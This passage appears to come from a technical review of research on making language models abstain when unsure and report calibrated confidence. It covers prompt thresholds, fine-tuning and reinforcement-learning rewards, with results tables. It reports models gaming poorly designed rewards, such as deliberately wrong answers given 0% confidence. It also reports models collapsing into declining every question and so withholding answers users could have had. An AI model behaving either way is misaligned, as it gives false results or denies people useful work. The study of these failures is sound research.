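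They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. For a threshold of 75%, the added text told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and explained that an abstention would count as 75% correct. For a threshold of 0, it told the model never to abstain. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores per question on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0:

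| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 (50%) | Penalty 3 (75%) | Penalty 9 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At the two highest thresholds, all four models would have scored better by abstaining every time, but the abstentions they did make still raised their scores. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.5 scored −1.01. If it had answered every question as accurately as it did when told to guess, it would have scored about 0.46 − 9 × 0.54 = −4.4. Gemini 3 Pro gained much less from abstaining. It scored −1.50, and the same calculation gives −1.9 for answering every question.

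The models' scores also imply that they fell well short of the required certainty. GPT-5 got about 50 questions in 100 right when it had to guess. If it got as many right at the 90% threshold, its score of −1.34 means that it got about 20 wrong, so 71% of its answers were right. If it got fewer right, the percentage was lower. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 72–74% for the other three models.

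Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. But a model that reasonably estimates its chances of being correct could also score badly if it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

#### A consistency check

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers the question twice, independently. The same model then sees the question and both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it responds "I don't know". The table shows how the check and the stated rule affected the score with a penalty of 1:

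| Model | No rule stated | No rule stated, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check alone improved the score more than stating the rule did for Gemini and GPT-5, and about as much for the other two models. The check also improved every model's score at penalties of 3 and 9. With no penalty, the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points.

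The check requires three runs of the model for each question, and it can't catch an error that the model makes both times. It is also an imprecise way to meet a certainty threshold, because it shows only whether two answers agree, not whether the chance of being right is 60% or 95%.

### Penalties and rewards in other prompts

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded less to penalties. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and asked for a confidence level with each answer. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged up to 100, which implies that a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. As the penalty rose, neither the models' abstention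 rates nor their stated confidence changed much. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain had a negligible effect.

The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold. The table shows scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + *L* to make them comparable across penalties, and always abstaining still scores 0.

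| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Score from the model's decisions | Score from applying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking)** | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| **Qwen3-Next (thinking)** | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

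GPT-5-nano rarely abstained, even though its average reported confidence was 51%, far below the 91% required when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10. Qwen3-Next's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence more often, but that confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 82 percentage points.

Applying the threshold to stated confidence improved every model's score, but all the scores stayed below 0. Abstaining on every question would have improved them more, so the improvement is weak evidence that stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

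RiskEval's prompt may explain part of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' results. It stated the penalty but not the threshold, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. It also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstention. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

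#### Rewarding abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) added three things to the prompt: a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and an abstention earned 0.4. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is above 70%.

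When a model abstained, the researchers asked it again for its best guess. These guesses showed how many abstentions had prevented an error and how many had withheld a right answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the announced points.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | Points per question |
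|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No added instructions** | 97% | 47% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| **Say "I don't know" if uncertain** | 29% | 78% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
| **I-CALM** | 56% | 65% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |

I-CALM separated wrong answers from right ones better than the plain instruction to say "I don't know". The share of wrong answers withheld exceeded the share of right answers withheld by 44 percentage points with I-CALM and by 35 with the plain instruction. But the answers the model gave with I-CALM were right only 65% of the time, below the 70% that the announced scoring required. Always abstaining would have scored higher, at 0.40. The plain instruction also scored higher than I-CALM because it produced far more abstentions, although it stated no threshold.

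Under that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%. Across the three models, I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better on average than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. For GPT-5 mini, however, a cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better.

Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining affected selective answering most. Asking models for their confidence helped prevent indiscriminate abstention, and the principles further concentrated abstentions on questions they would likely get wrong. Moon interprets these results to mean that whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward.

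### Prompt format and threshold in open models

Moon's November 2026 study tested separately whether models respond to the threshold and to the wording around it. It used four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. It tested three checkpoints from each family (versions saved at successive stages of post-training), for a total of 12. The main comparison used 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

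Moon stated the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' words, with and without one further line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by −0.8 percentage points. The table shows abstention rates for the final checkpoints of two of these families and for three other open models:

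| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 90% | Line only | Rule and line, 50% | Rule and line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| **Tulu 3 8B** | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| **Average of the 12 checkpoints** | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| **Phi-4 (14B)** | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 28% | 29% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

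A rate of 93% at the lowest threshold leaves little room for an increase. But the rates for Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Mistral rose by at most 3.4 points, even though they could have risen much further. Without the line, the 12 checkpoints abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher.

Other changes in wording also had large effects. At the same threshold of 75%, the models abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule, 10% under another, and 24% when the rule was stated as a penalty of 3 points. They abstained 55% of the time when told, with no threshold, to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, so the line does not work merely by making replies brief.

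Part of the variation comes from how researchers count abstentions. Under the rule alone, Moon's main grader counted as abstentions the many replies that neither stated an answer nor openly declined. A simpler method, which searched the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know", found almost no abstentions in OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

#### Decisions that no fixed threshold can explain

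If a model gives its answer a 70% chance of being right, it should answer at a threshold of 50% and decline at 75% and 90%. Whatever its estimate, it should never decline at a low threshold and then answer at a higher one. Moon stated the rule at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line, and checked each question for such reversals. They occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, with checkpoints ranging from 1.4% to 40.1%. The final version of OLMo 3 had the highest rate.

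The threshold might have changed a model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, or small changes in the prompt might have changed close decisions. In either case, the model would not be reliably following the stated rule.

With the extra line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. A model could do this and still follow the rule if it rated almost all its answers as less than 50% likely to be right. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and got 32% of those right when it had to answer them. Most of its abstentions were therefore appropriate, but it also withheld about 155 right answers.

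#### Supplying the probability

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon avoided this problem by showing each model a question, its own earlier answer, and the probability that the answer was correct. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, for example, it should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

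Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell between these two thresholds in cases where the rule called for a change, and subtracted the fall in cases where it did not. The score would be 1 for a model that followed the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignored the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

This is strong evidence that the models barely used the threshold, but it does not fully explain why. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's own assessments of the answer affected their choices about as much as the probability in the prompt did. A gradual response also scores well below 1, even if it is centred on the right threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and described the choice in the abstract, the average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. So some models can apply a threshold better to a number alone than to their own answers.

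#### Applying the threshold from outside

Moon also had software apply the threshold. The software released an answer only if the model's P(True) for that answer, recalibrated on questions with known answers, was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered with the extra line | Accuracy | Answered with the external threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| **75%** | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
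| **90%** | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Coverage now fell as the threshold rose, which the method guarantees. Under the extra line, the models chose their few answers well, with accuracy far above the 47% they would have reached on random questions. But at the 50% threshold they declined many questions worth answering, and the external threshold scored 0.067 higher per question on the scale where abstaining earns *t*. At 75% there was no clear difference, and at 90% the external threshold's advantage was only 0.006.

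These figures come from calibrating the system on questions from the same datasets used to test it. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA with a 75% threshold, it answered 29% of the questions. Its score was lower than always abstaining would have earned, and 0.071 below that of the models with the extra line. When it was calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still scored 0.104 above the models with the extra line at the 50% threshold. An external threshold controls how often a system answers, but the reliability of those answers depends on the calibration. Conformal methods can add a statistical guarantee when calibration and test conditions are similar.

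### Why a high abstention rate is not evidence of tracking

In one of Moon's results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the final version of OLMo 3 was told to require 75% certainty and abstained on 88% of 200 questions. It answered the other 24, all incorrectly. With no rule in the prompt, the same model had answered about 6% of the questions correctly, so its abstentions did not separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

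Its average score was −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31 in Kalai and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different questions and graders. Scores alone are not enough to distinguish a weak model that gets close to 0 by declining almost everything from a stronger one that scores about the same because it gives many right answers but too many wrong ones.

A flat abstention rate across thresholds does not prove that a model has failed. Suppose a model is certain of its answers to 60 questions, all of them right, and has no idea about 40 others. It should decline the same 40 at any threshold between 10% and 90%. The threshold matters only for questions the model might get right but is not certain about. The reversals and the right answers withheld are therefore stronger evidence against Moon's models than the flat rate is.

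Moon recommends that researchers report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and how the questions it answers compare with those answered by another method that answers the same number. Zong and colleagues' second attempt at declined questions helps with the third. Even a model that did well on all three might be basing its decisions only on how hard a question looks.

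### How far the results carry over to frontier models

Moon's main finding about small models does not directly extend to the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, which abstained more as the threshold rose. None of the four small models that Moon ran on SimpleQA Verified abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. Model size may partly explain the difference, since in three of the families Moon examined, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability.

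Models that responded to the threshold in that simplified test did not necessarily make better decisions in practice. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points. OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.33 at the 75% threshold, which is better than always abstaining, but its abstention rate also hardly changed as the threshold rose, so a model can score well at one threshold without adapting to others.

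The failure to reach the required certainty is more general. It appeared in Kalai and colleagues' four models and in RiskEval, which included commercial models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Wording probably affects larger models too, since the plain "I don't know" instruction cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 29%. But Kalai and colleagues did not vary the format separately from the threshold or report whether models reversed decisions on individual questions, so we can't tell from their results how consistently frontier models apply the rule.

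Newer models may also avoid the negative scores. In Artificial Analysis' October 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Even with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would score 59 − 9 × 5 = 14. The benchmark does not vary the required certainty, so the result shows that Carbon chose well which questions to answer at one level of caution, but it does not show whether the model would answer more questions if the penalty were smaller.

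## Training models to abstain

A prompt can make a model more cautious, but post-training changes the model's weights, so it could in principle teach the model which questions to decline. Researchers have tried fine-tuning on examples of abstention, as well as reinforcement learning that rewards either abstention or accurate statements of confidence.

### Fine-tuning on examples

In ordinary fine-tuning, every example question comes with its correct answer, whether or not the model knows it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches a model to guess. Their alternative makes training examples in three steps:

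1. The model answers each training question once.
2. The researchers label the question "certain" if the answer is right and "uncertain" if it is wrong.
3. They write out the question and its correct answer, ask whether the model is sure, and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" according to the label.

After this training, LLaMA-13B declined 96.6% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, compared with 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. On questions with answers, the researchers measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. On ParaRel topics absent from training, it rose from 64.1% to 77.3% for LLaMA-13B but fell from 78.1% to 74.6% for the smaller LLaMA-7B.

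The labels are only a rough guide to what the model knows. When a label is based on a single attempt, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. In a variant of the method, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". This fixes the share of "unsure" examples at 50%, regardless of how much the model knows.

A model may also do well in this training by learning which questions are hard for models in general, instead of recognising the gaps in its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues put the same training questions to GPT-3.5, a different model. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions labelled uncertain, and the researchers concluded that these questions are intrinsically more difficult.

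Training of this kind can also make models decline questions they could answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found a marked increase in this over-abstention after training, and attributed it partly to similar questions with conflicting labels. For example, a model may know one footballer's birthday but not another's. The two questions produce similar internal activations, but the model is trained to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other, so it may end up declining both.

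#### Building answers from what a model can produce

R-Tuning's examples still include correct answers that the model does not know, and later studies found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increases hallucination. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, avoid this by building each training answer from the model's own output:

1. The pretrained model sees four worked examples and then writes five responses to each training question.
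2. Software splits the responses into fragments, which are single statements, steps of reasoning or lines of code.
3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a correct solution or a Wikipedia article.
4. In biographies, the researchers delete the false statements. In mathematics, medicine and programming, where one step depends on another, they cut the response at its first error and write "Unsure from here".

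The researchers control how cautious the model becomes by choosing which of the five responses to train on. A less accurate response has more errors to remove, so training on it makes the model say less. But training on the two least accurate responses could produce a model that gives almost no correct content.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, a 2025 preprint, describes a Llama 3 70B model trained on all four subjects with the most cautious of the three settings the researchers kept. On average, 87% of the model's fragments were correct, compared with 51% for a model fine-tuned on the correct solutions, but its answers were much less complete. Its completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was 25%, which the abstract reports as 53% of that achieved with standard fine-tuning.

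These averages imply that for every 100 fragments full answers would need, the standard model gives roughly 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model gives about 25 right and 4 wrong. The HALT model avoids most errors but also withholds nearly half of the correct content.

In biographies, readers also can't tell when the model has left something out. If a biography mentions no award, the person may never have won one, or the model may have been unsure. For the other three subjects, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a version that keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". Its responses were about as complete as the standard model's, and its unmarked fragments were about as reliable as HALT's.

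#### Learning a style of refusal

A model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers always include the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation.

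That result suggests the model had learned to respond to an instruction. If it had learned to abstain whenever it detected a missing answer, removing the instruction should have had less effect.

The order of training can matter too. Son and colleagues fine-tuned models to decline both unsafe questions and questions they could not answer. Training the models to decline unsafe questions first substantially reduced their general ability and the number of correct answers they gave, while the reverse order preserved both. A developer who adds abstention to a model that already refuses unsafe requests may therefore suppress answers that have nothing to do with safety.

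### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *r*. As under I-CALM's scoring, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering pays when:

*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2

The threshold is 50% when *r* = 0, 65% when *r* = 0.3, and 25% when *r* = −0.5.

Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *TruthRL* (2025) shows why the reward needs three levels. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. With a two-level reward, both earn −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. With a three-level reward, the abstention earns 0, which is half a point above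 the group's average, so it becomes more likely. In the study's experiments, the two-level reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, while the three-level reward preserved it.

#### Errors and coverage

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied *r* for two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I Don't Know". The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares.

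| Model | *r* | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Granite 2B** | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 49% |
| **Granite 2B** | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 50% |
| **Granite 2B** | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 71% |
| **Granite 2B** | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| **Qwen 4B** | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 61% |
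| **Qwen 4B** | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| **Qwen 4B** | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 67% |
| **Qwen 4B** | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% | 82% |

Neither model abstained at *r* = −0.5, which is the best strategy under that reward. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model with any relevant knowledge should always answer.

Qwen did best at *r* = 0.3. Before training, when it could not abstain, it got 67.5% of the questions right and 32.5% wrong. Training cut the wrong answers by 22 percentage points and the right ones by 19.5. If training did not otherwise change its answers, nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it had previously got right. With random abstention, that share would have been about two-thirds.

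At *r* = 0, Qwen's abstentions brought no clear benefit. It was right on 67% of the questions it answered, compared with 71% for the untrained model when it could abstain. The test had only about 100 questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

#### Collapse into always abstaining

Granite declined every question at *r* = 0.3, which earned it 30 points per 100 questions. The untrained model would have earned −6 by answering them all. If Granite had behaved as it did after training with *r* = 0, it would have earned 15 − 6 + 0.3 × 78 = 32.4 points. Declining everything therefore reduced the reward by only 2.4 points, although a user would lose all 15 right answers.

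Collapse can also happen when answering would eventually earn much more reward than abstaining. *KARL* (2026) traces it to early training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstentions earn above-average reward, so training makes them more likely. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. It may then stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer.

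Developers often add a penalty to keep the model being trained from moving too far from the original. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), collapse can disable this safeguard too.

One proposed remedy is to adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. *TIAR* (2026) estimates *p*, the model's chance of being right, from the share of attempts in a group that are right. It bases the reward for abstaining on the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain forgone, (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. If the model is right in 20% of attempts, abstaining receives a reward of 0.6, and if it is right in 90%, abstaining receives a penalty of 0.8. This strengthens the signal on easy and hard questions but leaves the threshold for abstaining at 50%, because 1 − 2*p* exceeds the expected reward for answering, 2*p* − 1, only when *p* is below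 50%.

#### Too little abstention to reward

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach abstention when a model abstains too rarely to begin with. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so its groups of sampled responses almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with *r* = −0.25, it never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention. In one version they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". In another they followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The random version did better, even though it should have taught the model nothing about when to abstain. With *r* = −0.5, 57% of the random version's answers were right, compared with 39% of the R-Tuning version's. The original model had been right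 50% of the time.

The researchers attribute the collapse to the number of abstentions. About 60% of the responses were "I don't know" after fine-tuning on the model's errors, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. They suggest keeping abstentions to 20–30% of the training examples. That would limit the collapse, but it would also mean labelling some questions to meet a quota rather than to reflect what the model knows.

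### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A reward for abstaining teaches a model about one threshold. A reward for calibrated confidence asks it for a number, which software can later compare with any threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed such a method at MIT, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is:

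reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier score for a single answer.

#### Why honest reporting is optimal

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

*p* · (1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*) · *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

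Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, and its expected reward is then *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 if the model reports 70% confidence, but only about 0.43 if it reports 95%. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns at most 0.16 on average.

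The correctness term is essential because, without it, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A model that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier term alone did this, and its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero.

The logarithmic score also rewards honest reporting, but its penalties have no upper limit. When it is combined with the same correctness term, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher than an honest one whenever *p* is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed this in a simple game where a model predicted the next draw from five options after seeing at most five draws. A model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. A model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

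The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on ordinary questions in their tests. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can also exploit badly designed rewards of this kind on practical datasets. It gives general conditions that prevent this.

#### Accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and average results across six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

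| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base model)** | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| **Reward for correctness only** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| **The same, plus a separate confidence classifier** | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| **Reward for abstaining** | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
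| **RLCR** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with no clear loss of accuracy. The model trained only for correctness reported between 90% and 100% confidence for nearly every answer, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The comparison with the model rewarded for abstaining is less direct, because the researchers had to forbid that model to abstain to measure its confidence.

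The most relevant result for tracking comes from the questions with missing paragraphs. There, the AUROC was 0.80 for RLCR and 0.50 for the correctness-only model. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the remaining paragraphs mentioned only his films. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence and explained that the text gave no direct information. The other model simply called him American. (He was a Lithuanian-born Frenchman.)

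Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

#### Calibration across all thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same reward in a different way. The team, led from ByteDance, first tried to train Qwen3-4B to follow thresholds stated in the prompt. Each training question came with a random threshold *t* and a matching penalty for errors. The model's abstention rate barely changed with *t*, and the model declined questions even when *t* was 0. Moon's finding that small open models hardly use a stated threshold thus also held for a model trained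 to use one.

They then asked the model for a confidence *q* and let software abstain whenever *q* was below *t*. For each threshold, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward has two parts:

- For thresholds below *q*, the system answers. This part contributes *q* if the answer is right and −*q* if it is wrong.
- For thresholds above *q*, it abstains. This part contributes *q* − *q*² in either case.

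The total is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, as in RLCR. Maximising this reward therefore trains a model for every abstention threshold at once, without including a threshold in training.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics and tested it first on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90. GPT-5's was 0.71, although GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 40%.

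They also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. Multiplying these confidences to get an overall confidence could leave every step of a wrong solution overconfident, because ten steps at 80% each still give a suitably low total of 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead pushed the model to identify its weakest step, and raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79.

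#### Later refinements

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from responses it produces. If it almost always states 95% confidence, it will rarely state 30% and be rewarded for it when 30% is the better estimate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning to spread out the model's stated confidence. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this improved calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy.

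*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to confidence that the model expresses while reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the model so that the share of its responses giving a particular answer matches the probability that the answer is correct. It does not use stated confidence, because that can vary between responses that give the same answer. The method reduced average calibration error by up to 57% compared with the base model. Because it penalises agreement on a wrong answer, such training could in principle address errors that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy misses.

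### Whether the gains hold on new subjects

RLCR's results on other datasets varied widely around the average. Its calibration error was only 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the facts are more obscure and only 12% of its answers were right. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model invented a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" and gave that answer 25% confidence. The model trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. RLCR gives software a better basis for withholding such an answer, but it does not train the model to withhold it.

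On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's calibration error was 0.30, much worse than the 0.09 of the model trained only for correctness. That model always reported high confidence, and its calibration error was low because it was right about 90% of the time. RLCR still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50, so recalibration could correct its confidence levels.

In a harder test of transfer, Wu and colleagues took the model they had trained only on mathematics and evaluated it on SimpleQA. The calibration error in this table is a smoothed version of ECE.

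| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B before training** | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| **Qwen3-4B after training** | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| **Grok 4** | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking)** | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| **GPT-5** | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The small model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error but was only about a tenth as accurate. The abstract also describes it as on par with Grok 4, but Grok 4's calibration error was a third lower. Both larger models were among the leading ones in 2025, and the comparison doesn't cover their successors.

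The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is the better evidence of transfer, since the model had received no training on factual questions. But its confidence was still far too high to use without adjustment. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have chosen correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, compared with 94% if it had always abstained. It would have given wrong answers to at least 40 of every 100 questions, down from about 80 before training.

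Not every signal transferred to other subjects. During training, a second network called a critic learned to predict whether the model's answer would earn the reward. On BeyondAIME, its predictions had a calibration error of 0.06, lower than that of any stated confidence, but on SimpleQA the error was 0.67. Good calibration on the training subject is therefore a poor guide to calibration on other subjects.

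### What developers report

Some developers have described rewarding abstention when training their own models. The Beam model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention or a hedged answer, and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives TruthRL's +1, 0 and −1, so the two sets of rewards are equivalent. Because hedging earns as much as abstaining, this reward alone gives the model no reason to say "I don't know" rather than hedge a doubtful claim.

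Other developers' published figures cover results more than methods. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and the net score in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 measure how often the models answer wrongly, but neither shows what training produced the result. A developer could lower the rate of wrong answers by rewarding abstention, rewarding calibrated confidence, or fine-tuning on examples, and each method would leave different weaknesses on unfamiliar questions.

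## Setting the threshold outside the model

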